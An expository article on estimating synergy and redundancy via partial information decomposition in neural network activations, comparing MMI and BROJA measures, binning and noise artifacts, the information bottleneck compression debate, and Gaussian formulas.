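# Estimating synergy and redundancy from high-dimensional continuous neural activations

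## Redundancy, synergy and what it means to estimate them

Partial information decomposition (PID) is a method in information theory for dividing up the information that several variables, called sources, carry about another variable, called the target. With two sources, there are four parts. Redundancy is information about the target that each source provides on its own. Each source may also have unique information, which the other does not provide. Synergy is information available only from both sources together.

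*Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced partial information decomposition. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates synergy and redundancy with two letters. If one letter contains an encrypted message and the other contains the instructions for decrypting it, neither is useful alone, but together they convey the whole message. This is synergy. If both letters contain the same plain message, the recipient has the same information twice, which is redundancy.

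Neuroscientists took up PID to study how groups of neurons or brain areas encode a stimulus, and researchers now also apply it to artificial neural networks. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose using it as a test, in which a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task. Measuring that information is difficult for two reasons. First, Shannon's information theory does not determine how large the redundancy is, even when every probability is known exactly. Second, researchers studying a network or a brain don't know the probabilities and have only a finite set of measurements.

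### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. If the target M takes the value m with probability p(m), its entropy in bits is

H(M) = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has none. Once an observer learns the value of a source X, some uncertainty about M may remain. Its average over the values of X is the conditional entropy H(M|X). Mutual information is the reduction:

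I(M;X) = H(M) − H(M|X) = Σ p(m,x) log₂ [p(m,x) / (p(m) p(x))].

The mutual information I(M;X) is zero exactly when M and X are independent. It therefore captures any dependence between them, including nonlinear relationships that correlation can miss, which is much of its appeal for studying neurons and networks. Treating two sources X and Y as one combined variable gives the joint information I(M;X,Y).

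Conditional mutual information is what X adds for an observer who already has Y:

I(M;X|Y) = H(M|Y) − H(M|X,Y) = I(M;X,Y) − I(M;Y).

This last quantity, the conditional mutual information, can include more than the unique information of X. X may hold information that Y lacks, or it may unlock information that neither holds alone, as the decryption instructions do, and conditional mutual information counts both.

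### Three equations and four unknowns

The four parts (Red for redundancy, Unq for unique information, Syn for synergy) have to add up to the Shannon quantities:

I(M;X,Y) = Red + Unq(X) + Unq(Y) + Syn

I(M;X) = Red + Unq(X)

I(M;Y) = Red + Unq(Y)

The left-hand sides can be computed from the probabilities, but the equations don't determine the four parts on the right-hand sides, because there are, as Riedl and Rosas put it, "three equations and four unknowns". Once one part is defined, the other three follow by subtraction. If one definition gives a redundancy 0.1 bits higher than another, it also gives a synergy 0.1 bits higher and makes each unique information 0.1 bits lower.

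Subtracting the second and third equations from the first removes both unique terms and leaves

I(M;X,Y) − I(M;X) − I(M;Y) = Syn − Red.

The left-hand side is the co-information. Its sign varies in the literature. *Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013) uses the opposite sign, so a positive value means redundancy. Co-information needs no definitions beyond Shannon's, and for decades it was the standard measure of synergy in neuroscience. However, it gives only the difference between synergy and redundancy, not the amount of each. Williams and Beer constructed a case with half a bit of each, where the co-information is zero.

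Many definitions also require that no part be negative. Combined with the three equations, that requirement confines redundancy to a range:

max{0, I(M;X) + I(M;Y) − I(M;X,Y)} ≤ Red ≤ min{I(M;X), I(M;Y)}.

Sometimes the lower and upper limits on redundancy are equal, and the choice of definition doesn't matter. For example, let M be a fair bit and let X and Y both be copies of it. Either copy removes all uncertainty about M, so I(M;X) and I(M;Y) are both 1 bit. The second copy adds nothing, so I(M;X,Y) is also 1 bit. The lower limit is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, which equals the upper limit. Redundancy is therefore 1 bit, the other parts are zero, and the co-information is −1 bit.

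Exclusive-or is the opposite case, where X and Y are independent fair bits and M is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. If an observer learns that X is 0, they know that M equals Y, but Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so I(M;X) is zero. By symmetry, I(M;Y) is also zero. X and Y together determine M, so the joint information is 1 bit. Since neither source alone carries information about M, the redundant and unique information are zero, the whole bit is synergy, and the co-information is +1.

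When the target holds two bits, the Shannon quantities may not determine redundancy and synergy. Suppose M consists of two independent fair bits, with X a copy of one and Y a copy of the other. Each source then provides 1 bit and the pair provides 2. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (Griffith and Koch, 2012) gives a second system, which combines the copy and exclusive-or examples. Both sources contain the same letter, which is one bit of M, and each also contains a digit. The exclusive-or of the two digits is the other bit of M. Each source again provides 1 bit (the letter) and the pair 2, so all three Shannon quantities match those of the first system. Yet the first system appears to have no redundancy or synergy, while the second has one bit of each. The equations allow any redundancy between 0 and 1 bit in both.

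### What MMI and BROJA count as shared

A redundancy measure is a definition that picks one value from the range. Minimum mutual information (MMI) is the simplest:

Red = min{I(M;X), I(M;Y)}.

MMI counts all the information in the less informative source as shared, whatever it is about. Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, showed that several earlier definitions reduce to this measure for Gaussian variables when the target is a single number, and gave it its name. Under MMI the weaker source never has unique information, and synergy is whatever the weaker source adds once the stronger is known. Because synergy rises with redundancy, MMI gives the largest redundancy and the largest synergy that any non-negative decomposition can give, so when a paper uses it and reports a great deal of synergy, the amount may partly reflect the choice of measure.

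BROJA, named after the initials of Bertschinger, Rauh, Olbrich, Jost and Ay, defines unique information using two people who must each choose an action whose reward depends on M. One sees only X and the other sees only Y. X has unique information about M if, for some set of actions and rewards, the person who sees X can expect a higher reward than the person who sees Y. If randomly blurring Y can reproduce the way X relates to M, no such set exists and X has no unique information. Whether X has unique information therefore depends on how X and Y each relate to M, but not on how they relate to each other.

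To turn the idea into a quantity, they consider every joint distribution q(m,x,y) that keeps both source–target pairs as they are, so that q(m,x) = p(m,x) and q(m,y) = p(m,y). The joint information differs from one of these distributions to another, and its smallest value is the union information:

Union = min over all such q of I_q(M;X,Y).

Synergy is the true joint information minus the union information. Redundancy is I(M;X) + I(M;Y) − Union, and the unique information of X is Union − I(M;Y). Griffith and Koch independently reached the same measure, describing synergy as the whole minus the union of its parts, whereas older work had subtracted the sum of the parts. BROJA counts as synergy only the information that the separate relationships of X and Y to M cannot account for, and it counts as redundancy the information in one source for which the other could substitute.

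In the exclusive-or example, M is independent of X and also of Y. Three independent coins have the same pair distributions and a joint information of zero, so the union information is zero and the full bit is synergy. With two copies of one bit, the pair distributions force X and Y to equal M. Only one joint distribution is possible, so the union information is 1 bit and the redundancy is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. When each source copies a different bit of M, again only one joint distribution is possible, but the union information is 2 bits, and redundancy and synergy are both zero. In the letter-and-digit system, an independent coin can replace the exclusive-or bit without changing either pair distribution. This lowers the joint information from 2 bits to 1, so BROJA gives one bit of redundancy and one of synergy.

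MMI cannot distinguish those last two systems because it uses only the three Shannon quantities, which are the same in both. In *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) state the usual criticism that MMI captures the amount of information in each source but not its content.

The table gives values in bits. Its last row is an example from Williams and Beer in which M has three equally likely outcomes, X indicates whether one particular outcome occurred, and Y does the same for a different outcome.

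| System | I(M;X) | I(M;Y) | I(M;X,Y) | Co-information | MMI: redundancy, synergy | BROJA: redundancy, synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| A different bit in each source | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Shared letter, exclusive-or of digits | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Three outcomes | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.58 | −0.25 | 0.92, 0.67 | 0.25, 0 |

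Williams and Beer's own measure, I_min, takes the smaller of the two sources' contributions for each outcome of the target, then averages over the outcomes. On the three-outcome example, it gives a synergy of a third of a bit. The synergy of this small system is therefore two thirds of a bit, one third of a bit or zero, depending on the measure, even though the probabilities are known exactly.

*Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) raises a further objection to MMI. Ideally, the decomposition of a system made of two independent parts would be the sum of the parts' separate decompositions. BROJA has this property, which the paper calls additivity, but MMI does not, as the third row of the table shows. MMI finds one bit of unique information and no redundancy or synergy when each bit of the target is taken alone, but one bit of redundancy and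 one bit of synergy when the two are taken together.

MMI requires less computation than BROJA. It needs three mutual informations and a comparison, whereas BROJA needs a search over distributions, and for discrete data the number of quantities in that search can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Some critics argue that BROJA's minimisation inflates the correlation between the sources and so overstates redundancy, and others find the underlying decision problem too restrictive. BROJA also covers only two sources, while MMI extends to the larger decompositions that three or more sources require.

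Not everyone accepts that redundancy is zero when each source copies a different bit of the target. The target's four outcomes could be renamed A, B, C and D without changing the probabilities, so nothing in the probabilities shows that the target is a pair of bits. On one view, the sources then do share information, since each can rule out the same amount of probability. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition and find no consensus among them. Several of the properties that researchers have asked of a measure contradict one another, so no measure will satisfy everyone.

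### Sources, targets and samples in a network

An artificial neural network consists of units, usually in successive layers, and each unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations of other units. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, layers also contain attention heads, which combine information from different positions in a text. A source can be a single unit, which gives one number per observation, or an attention head or whole layer, which gives many. The target may be the correct label for an input, the network's output, or activity at a later moment.

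A sample is one joint observation of the sources and the target. For an image classifier, it is usually one input image, and for a language model, it may be one token, the word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes at each step. For brain recordings, Lorenz and colleagues count one sample per stimulus presentation in some experiments and one per time point when the brain is at rest. Time points, like tokens in one response, come from a continuous process, and neighbouring ones may resemble each other, so a thousand of them can provide much less information than a thousand independent inputs.

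Published studies choose quite different sources and targets. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, 2022) uses the individual neurons of a layer as sources and the classification label as the target, in networks whose activations take only a limited set of values. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) looks for repetition in the written reasoning of language models. Its two sources are the current reasoning step and everything before it, and its target is the model's final answer.

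In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) use pairs of attention heads as sources and the activity of the same two heads at the next token as the target. They have each model generate 100 tokens per prompt and record one number per head per token. Their main finding is that heads in the middle layers interact mostly through synergy, while heads in the early and late layers interact mostly through redundancy.

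The parts of the decomposition depend on which variable is the target, even though mutual information and co-information are symmetric. In the three-outcome example, X and Y have some synergy about M under I_min. If X is the target instead, with M and Y as the sources, the synergy is zero because M alone determines X. A description of the synergy between two heads is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the target.

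### Variables, measure and estimator

A published figure for synergy combines three choices, and it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of another.

Estimation starts with choosing the variables. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reduce each head's output, a high-dimensional vector, to its length (its L2 norm), which they describe as a simplification. Two outputs of equal length that point in opposite directions become the same number, so any information in the direction of the outputs is lost before the decomposition begins. Halder and colleagues instead convert each reasoning step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and then sort the embeddings into discrete categories.

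The studies also use different measures. Halder and colleagues use BROJA. Sources disagree about the attention-head study. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give I_min in their methods, while Riedl and Rosas say the study used MMI. The three-outcome example shows that switching between I_min and MMI can double the synergy, but not whether it would change the pattern across layers.

The estimator is the rule that turns a finite sample into a value for the chosen measure. The simplest is the plug-in estimator, which uses quantities computed from the sample in place of the true ones. For discrete variables, it uses the observed frequency of each combination of values as its probability. For variables assumed to be jointly Gaussian, it uses the sample covariance matrix as the true covariance matrix.

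An estimator can be wrong even when the measure is sound. Let M, X and Y be independent fair coins, so that every part of the decomposition is zero, and toss all three four times. Suppose each combination of X and Y comes up once. The four values of M will then match the exclusive-or of X and Y with probability 1/16, and when they do, the plug-in estimator returns a full bit of synergy under MMI, BROJA and I_min. With more samples, this error tends to zero. But more data will not remove the disagreement between MMI and BROJA on the system in which each source copies a different bit, because they define redundancy differently.

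Synergy minus redundancy equals the co-information, so whether a given pair of sources has more synergy than redundancy about a target is the same under every measure that obeys the three equations. A claim about which is larger can still be wrong because of the estimator or the choice of variables. The amount of synergy does depend on the measure, and so does the score behind the attention-head result. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compute that score by ranking heads by synergy, ranking them again by redundancy, and subtracting one rank from the other. A change of measure can reorder both lists even if every co-information stays the same.

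## Precision, noise and binning

Activations in a neural network are real numbers with many digits, so the same combination of values rarely occurs twice, and the discrete plug-in estimator can't be given useful frequencies. The usual remedy is binning, which replaces each activation with the interval it falls in. In many networks, however, the true information is infinite or the same for every layer, so the binned information can't converge to a finite value that differs between layers as the intervals shrink. Any differences between layers in the binned information come from the binning.

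### Infinite information in deterministic networks

Most networks are deterministic after training, meaning that the same input always produces the same activations. Suppose a unit's input V is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and its activation T rises whenever V rises. Measuring T precisely enough to tell which half of the range V lies in gives 1 bit about V. Measuring it precisely enough to tell which quarter gives 2 bits, and each further halving adds another bit. If T is known exactly, the range can be halved without limit, so I(V;T) is infinite.

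Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, notes that the same holds for continuous inputs and many common activation functions, which units apply to the weighted sum of their inputs. These include tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. In partial information decomposition, if the sources exactly determine a continuous target, such as the next layer's activations, their joint information about it is infinite. Computing the synergy can then mean subtracting infinity from infinity, which is undefined.

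With a finite dataset, the information is finite, but a related problem remains. Suppose the input is one of N equally likely images. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that with a strictly increasing activation function and almost any choice of weights, the mapping from images to activations is injective, meaning that different images produce different activations. The exact activations therefore identify the image, so every layer has log₂ N bits of information about the input before, during and after training, which is 12 bits for 4,096 images.

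If the target is the label, the mutual information is finite because it cannot exceed the label's entropy. But an injective layer preserves all the information the input has about the label, because its activations identify the image. This holds whether the network is untrained with random weights or classifies every image correctly.

A single unit with a strictly increasing activation function will usually produce a different number for every image in the dataset. Let X and Y be two such units, let M be the label, and suppose each image has only one label. Then I(M;X), I(M;Y) and I(M;X,Y) all equal H(M). The lower and upper limits on redundancy both equal H(M) too, so every non-negative decomposition makes the two units entirely redundant, whatever the network has learned. The computer's rounding seldom changes this, because a 32-bit number can take about four billion values, far more than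 the number of images in most datasets.

### Bins, noise and quantised networks

Getting a finite value that depends on what the network has learned requires limiting the precision of the activations. The simplest option is to run the network as usual and bin the recorded activations afterwards. Equal-width bins divide a unit's range into intervals of the same length. Equal-population bins divide it into intervals that contain the same number of samples, for example by splitting at the median for two bins or at the quartiles for four.

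A deterministic network sends each input to exactly one bin, so the mutual information between the input and the binned activation equals the entropy of the binned activation, H(Bin(T)). Choosing more bins can therefore increase the estimate. If T is uniformly distributed, R equal-width bins give log₂ R bits, which is 4.9 bits for 30 bins and 5.9 bits for 60.

Binning discards digits that later layers still receive, so the estimated information can increase from one layer to the next. Suppose two equally likely inputs produce activations of 0.015 and 0.035, and the bins are 0.1 wide. Both activations fall in the first bin, so the binned information about the input is zero. If the next layer multiplies them by 10, they become 0.15 and 0.35, which fall in different bins and give 1 bit. This apparent increase contradicts the data processing inequality, which states that processing a signal cannot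 add information about its origin. The inequality holds for the true information, but as Geiger points out, it need not hold for estimates.

Adding random noise to the activations also limits precision. Two activations that differ by much less than the typical noise become hard to tell apart, so the noise level acts like the bin width. If the researcher adds noise only to the recorded values, the result is as arbitrary as with bins. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) therefore distinguishes noise that is part of the measurement from noise that is part of the network.

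Goldfeld and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit, during both training and evaluation, and pass the noisy value to the next layer. The mutual information is then finite, obeys the data processing inequality, and describes what later layers could recover. Small amounts of noise had little effect on accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. A network without noise made about 50 validation errors, and networks with noise of standard deviation 0.05 and 0.1 made 50 and 51. The count rose to 86 at 0.2 and to about 2,200 at 0.5.

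The drawback of this approach is that any good estimator needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of units in the layer. Even for a network with at most 12 units per layer, the theorem behind their method required four billion samples to guarantee an average error of about 1.2 bits. They used four million, after checking that adding more did not change the results.

The third option is to run the network itself on rounded values. Ehrlich limits each unit to four or eight activation levels in both training and evaluation. With eight levels, a tanh unit can output −1, −5/7, −3/7 and so on up to 1. Ehrlich rounds each activation to the nearest level in evaluation, and up or down at random in training, with the nearer level more likely. The random rounding makes training more robust. The weights keep their full precision.

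Rounding activations inside the network differs from binning them in the analysis because the next layer receives only the rounded values. It can't use digits that the analysis ignores, so the information is finite and the data processing inequality holds. A layer of five units with eight levels each has 8⁵ = 32,768 possible patterns, or at most 15 bits. The MNIST training set has 60,000 images, so some images must share a pattern. The networks still classified about 95% of test images correctly, with either four or eight levels. Ehrlich also treats the training set as the complete population of inputs, so the probabilities are exact and have no sampling error.

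Quantised networks are the cleanest of these remedies, but they have to be built for the purpose, so anyone studying an existing full-precision model would have to alter it first. Quantisation also suits activation functions with a limited range, whereas ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, has no upper limit. In a network for small colour photographs that used ReLU in its early layers, Ehrlich quantised only the later tanh layers. Finally, quantisation helps only if the layer is narrow enough. A layer of 1,000 units with two levels each has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, so it could still assign a different pattern to every image in a dataset.

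### The dispute over compression

A dispute about how networks learn depended on these choices. According to the information bottleneck theory of deep learning, a good internal representation keeps the input information that is relevant to the label and discards the rest. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, looked for this pattern in small tanh networks that sorted 4,096 input patterns into two classes and had layers of between 2 and 12 units. They divided each unit's range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal-width bins and tracked the information calculated from the binned activations during training, repeating the calculation with 50 random initialisations.

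They found two phases. In the first, which was short, the layers gained information about the label. In the second, which took up most of the training, the layers lost information about the input. They called this loss compression and attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. They also believed compression was largely responsible for the ability of deep networks to avoid overfitting, which means fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones.

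Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the compression result with the original code and then replaced tanh with ReLU. Because ReLU has no upper limit, they used 100 equal-width bins between the smallest and largest activations during training. With ReLU, the information about the input rose throughout training, with no compression phase. Compression still appeared in tanh networks trained on all the examples at once instead of in random batches, so the randomness of the training method could not be its main cause.

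A model of a single hidden unit shows how binning affects estimates of the mutual information between input and activation. The unit multiplies a Gaussian random input by a weight and applies tanh, and the activations are sorted into 30 bins. With a small weight, the activations lie close to zero and occupy few bins. As the weight grows, they spread over more bins and the estimate rises. With a very large weight, nearly every activation is close to −1 or 1, so the two outermost bins contain almost all of them and the estimate falls to about 1 bit. The true information is infinite at every nonzero weight, because the exact activation still determines the input. Training tends to increase the weights, so the estimate for a tanh network can rise and then fall during training.

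Saxe and colleagues also tried two other estimators, one that places a smooth bump (a kernel) around each data point and one based on the distances between neighbouring points. The contrast between tanh and ReLU remained. The true information cannot fall in a deterministic tanh network, so the agreement among estimators does not show that it did, although such agreement would usually suggest that a result is real. The kernel estimator, for instance, limits precision through the width of the bump, much as bins do.

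Goldfeld and colleagues recalculated the information in the original tanh network with bins of different sizes. The curves changed with bin size and approached a flat line at 12 bits, the full entropy of the 4,096 inputs, as the bins shrank. The long decline, which had seemed to be a general feature of learning, appeared only when the bins were coarse enough.

They argue that the binned curves had nevertheless tracked clustering. During training, activations for inputs of the same class move closer together and occupy fewer bins, so the entropy of the bins falls. Distances between activations, which can be measured without bins, also showed this clustering. In the noisy version of the network, the true information could change, and it fell as the clusters tightened. With larger noise the decline was slight, because the noise had already blurred together the points within each cluster and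 tightening removed little more information. Large noise could therefore hide compression, as small bins could.

The link between compression and good performance on new examples also weakened. When Goldfeld and colleagues constrained the noisy network's weights during training to discourage tight clusters, compression almost disappeared. Test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% for the network that compressed. Test loss rose late in training only for the network that compressed.

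Of the 20 studies Geiger compares, five found no compression and another nine gave an inconsistent picture. Only one is listed as calculating the information exactly, for a network with random binary units, and it found no compression on the original dataset. Geiger concludes that reported compression is often geometric, meaning that activations shrink or cluster, which lowers the estimated information. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) tracked a larger network with noisy layers and found no clear large-scale compression phase. The number of rises and falls in information varied from layer to layer.

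### The number and type of bins

A decomposition needs a larger probability table than a single mutual information does. If each of two sources has R bins and the target has S values, the table has R²S cells. With ten labels, that is 1,000 cells for ten bins and 9,000 for 30 bins. If each source is a group of d units with R bins per unit, the table has R²ᵈS cells. Two groups of five units, with three bins per unit and ten labels, need 590,490 cells.

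Using too few bins hides differences between activations that may matter for the target, while using too many leaves most cells empty or with a single sample. If a combination of X and Y bins occurs only once in the data, the plug-in estimator treats it as a perfect predictor of the label it occurred with. With R bins per source, there are R² combinations, so samples become sparse for pairs before they do for single sources. The false information therefore tends to appear first in the joint information, where it looks like synergy. With still finer bins, each source alone also seems to predict the label perfectly, and false redundancy replaces the false synergy. Correcting for limited samples can reduce these errors but cannot restore detail lost in binning.

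In wide layers, there may be no bin size that is both fine enough for single units and coarse enough for the whole layer. Goldfeld and colleagues gave each unit of an MNIST network two bins, one for negative activations and one for positive. The entropy of the binned layer still stayed close to its maximum for 10,000 images, about 13.3 bits, in every layer they examined and throughout training. Two bins are very coarse for one unit, but a layer of 128 units then has 2¹²⁸ cells, enough to separate practically every image. When the researchers binned units individually, the entropy of most units gradually declined, a change that did not appear in the entropy of the whole layer.

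The position of the bins matters as well as their number. Replacing a variable with an invertible function of it does not change its mutual information with a target. For example, a unit's activation A and its cube A³ carry the same information about any target, since each can be calculated from the other. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby gave this invariance as a reason for using mutual information to compare networks. Estimates from equal-width bins lack this invariance. If A runs from 0 to 1, two equal-width bins split both A and A³ at 0.5, but A³ = 0.5 corresponds to A ≈ 0.79. Samples with A between 0.5 and 0.79 therefore fall in the upper bin for A and the lower bin for A³, which can change the estimated information.

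Rescaling has the same effect when the bin width is fixed. In a ReLU network, one can double the weights and bias that feed a unit and halve the weights that leave it. This doubles the unit's activation but leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. The unit's binned information may still rise, because its activations now spread over more bins. Saxe and colleagues make a similar point with a family of linear networks that compute the same function but differ in measured information once one assumes noise in their activations.

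Setting the bins by each unit's observed range removes the effect of simple rescaling but makes the result sensitive to extreme values. One very large activation can stretch the range until nearly all the other samples share a bin. Using one set of bins for a whole training run causes a related problem. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the network is different at every epoch (a pass through the training data), so such estimates mix unrelated factors.

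Equal-population bins depend only on the order of the samples, so applying a strictly increasing function to a unit's activations leaves each sample in the same bin, and one extreme value has little effect. However, if a ReLU unit outputs zero for 60% of inputs, no boundary can divide its samples in half. With R bins and no ties, a single unit always has an entropy of log₂ R bits, so if the researcher recalculates the bins at each epoch, this entropy can never show compression, no matter how tightly the activations cluster. Equal-population binning is also not invariant to transformations that mix several units, such as replacing two activations by their sum and difference.

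### Synergy created by the bins

Binning can also turn redundancy into synergy, even when the probabilities are known exactly. Let U be drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and let the target M be 1 when U lies in the middle third of that range and 0 otherwise. The entropy of M is 0.918 bits. Let the two sources be A = U^0.631 and B = U^1.710, which both increase with U and run from 0 to 1. Either source determines U and therefore M. Each source alone provides all 0.918 bits, as does the pair, so all the information is redundant and the synergy is zero.

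With two equal-width bins per source, the boundary is at 0.5. A reaches 0.5 when U is 1/3, and B reaches it when U is 2/3. The bin of A therefore shows only whether U is above 1/3. If U is below 1/3, which has probability 1/3, M must be 0. Otherwise M is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is 0.667 bits, so the binned A provides 0.918 − 0.667 ≈ 0.252 bits. By symmetry, so does the binned B. The pair still provides all 0.918 bits, because the two bins together show which third U is in.

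Under MMI, redundancy is therefore 0.252 bits and the remaining 0.667 bits are synergy. BROJA gives the same answer because it can change how the two binned sources are paired while keeping each one's relationship to M fixed. When M is 1, A is always in its upper bin and B in its lower. When M is 0, each source is in its upper bin half the time, and in the real system both are in the upper bin or both are in the lower. BROJA can instead put them in opposite bins. B then adds no information about M beyond what A provides, so the union information is 0.252 bits and the synergy is again 0.667 bits.

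Binning created all of that synergy by removing different details from the two sources, so each source could supply what the other had lost. The next table gives the results of the same calculation with other bins. The probabilities are exact, and the values are in bits.

| Bins per source | I(M;A) | I(M;B) | I(M;A,B) | MMI redundancy | MMI synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0 |
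| 2, equal-width | 0.252 | 0.252 | 0.918 | 0.252 | 0.667 |
| 3, equal-width | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.308 | 0.154 | 0.150 |
| 4, equal-width | 0.759 | 0.558 | 0.918 | 0.558 | 0.159 |
| 30, equal-width | 0.883 | 0.877 | 0.918 | 0.877 | 0.035 |
| 2, equal-population | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, equal-population | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0 |
| 4, equal-population | 0.459 | 0.459 | 0.459 | 0.459 | 0 |

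The samples have the same order in A and B, so equal-population binning always makes the two sources identical and never creates synergy here. It can still lose information. With two bins, the boundary is at the middle of the middle third, so each bin contains the same proportion of samples with M = 1 and the binned sources carry no information about M.

The table shows about 0.15 bits of synergy for both three and four equal-width bins, although the correct value is zero. A researcher who tried only those two settings might conclude that the estimate is robust. Trying 30 bins, or equal-population bins, would reveal the error.

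### Binned decompositions of neurons and trained networks

With suitable bins, a discrete calculation can come close to a continuous one. One test of a continuous estimator for BROJA compared it with a discrete calculation on two models of three neurons, in which two Gaussian inputs determine one output. The range of each input, from −8 to 8, was divided into 16 equal-width bins, and the probability of each of the 256 resulting squares was calculated from the Gaussian density. The output was divided into three equal-population bins, and each square was assigned to a bin according to the output at its centre. A discrete BROJA program was then run on the resulting table.

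When the developers varied the strength of one connection, the normalised binned and continuous versions of all four parts followed similar curves in both models. This is useful evidence that the continuous method works, but weak evidence for binning in general. The developers knew the input distribution, so they had no sampling error, and they presented these bins as a scheme that leads to agreement. They did not show how much the curves would change with different bins.

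Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks solving multiple tasks*, binned the activations of trained networks whose true synergy and redundancy were unknown. Most of the networks had two hidden layers of ten units. For the hidden layers, they usually took pairs of units in one layer as the sources and the whole next layer as the target, then averaged the results over pairs. Some networks learned to copy one of two input bits or to compute their exclusive-or. Others controlled an agent in a simulated three-dimensional environment, where barriers represented the bits and the agent had to move in the correct direction to get a reward.

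For the logic tasks, they used the plug-in estimator with three bins covering activations from 0 to 5, where most activations fell. They chose three bins to get enough samples for each combination of sources and target. They also used ReLU units to avoid the tanh effect that Saxe and colleagues had described. For a third set of networks, which performed decision tasks adapted from neuroscience, they used a Gaussian copula estimator, which works on continuous values without binning.

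Proca and colleagues repeated the logic and simulated-environment analyses with 3, 4, 5 and 10 equal-population bins, limiting the range to reduce the influence of extreme activations, and found the results "qualitatively similar". They also calculated everything with both MMI and I_min. Both measures showed the same main patterns, though MMI gave slightly more synergy. These patterns included higher redundancy after training with dropout (randomly switching off units during training), and higher synergy when agents that had learned a two-bit exclusive-or went on to train on a three-bit version.

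This is a better check than most binned studies offer, but it tests the logic tasks less strictly than the range of 3 to 10 bins suggests. Two input bits have only four combinations, so a trained network with fixed weights and no dropout can produce at most four activation patterns. At full precision, a unit with a different activation for each input would identify the input by itself, and two such units would be entirely redundant. Synergy can therefore appear only where ReLU zeros or the bins give different inputs the same value. If a unit's four activations are distinct and equally common, four equal-population bins already separate them, so ten bins cannot separate them further. The agents received more varied inputs, including distances and positions, so changing the bins was a stronger test for them. In both cases, the agreement is better evidence for the direction of the effects than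 for the amount of synergy, which Proca and colleagues report as a share of the total information.

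## Exact formulas for Gaussian activations

Another approach to continuous activations is to assume that the sources and the target are jointly Gaussian. Every weighted sum of the variables then follows a bell curve, and every dependence between them is linear. The decomposition depends only on the covariance matrix, a table of each variable's variance and each pair's covariance, so there are no bins to choose. Redundancy and synergy are easy to compute from this matrix under MMI, but BROJA required a numerical search until October 2026, when a general formula appeared.

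### Information as a ratio of determinants

Suppose first that M and X are single numbers. Observing X allows a better prediction of M, and the variance of the remaining error is the conditional variance. The mutual information is half the logarithm of the variance before divided by the variance after. If the correlation between M and X is ρ, a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance remains, so

I(M;X) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²).

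A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.21 bits, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 1.20 bits. If X has gain g, then X = gM + noise, where M and the noise are independent and each have variance 1. The conditional variance of M given X is then 1/(1 + g²), and the information is ½ log₂(1 + g²).

When M and X are vectors, covariance matrices replace the variances. Write Σ_M for the covariance matrix of M, Σ_X for that of X, and Σ_MX for the covariances between the two (Σ_XM is the same table with rows and columns swapped). The errors of the best prediction of M from X have the covariance matrix

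Γ_X = Σ_M − Σ_MX Σ_X⁻¹ Σ_XM.

The square root of a covariance matrix's determinant is proportional to the volume of the region in which the vector usually lies. The mutual information compares the volumes before and after observing X:

I(M;X) = ½ log₂(det Σ_M / det Γ_X).

One bit of information means X halves the volume. Γ_Y is the corresponding matrix for Y, and Γ_XY is the one for both sources together.

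Unlike binned estimates, this formula gives the same value after any invertible linear transformation of a source or the target.

The formula also gives finite values for many deterministic networks, because it treats the error of a linear prediction as noise. For example, if X is a standard Gaussian variable and M = X³, their correlation is about 0.77 and the formula gives 0.66 bits, although the true information is infinite. A Gaussian PID of real activations therefore describes a Gaussian system with the same covariances, and is exact for the activations only if they are Gaussian.

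### Why the measures agree when the target is one number

Barrett proved that for a Gaussian system with a one-dimensional target and sources of any dimension, a large class of measures reduces to MMI, so at least one source has no unique information. The class contains every non-negative decomposition in which the redundancy and unique information depend only on how each source relates to the target, and not on how the sources relate to each other. It includes BROJA and I_min.

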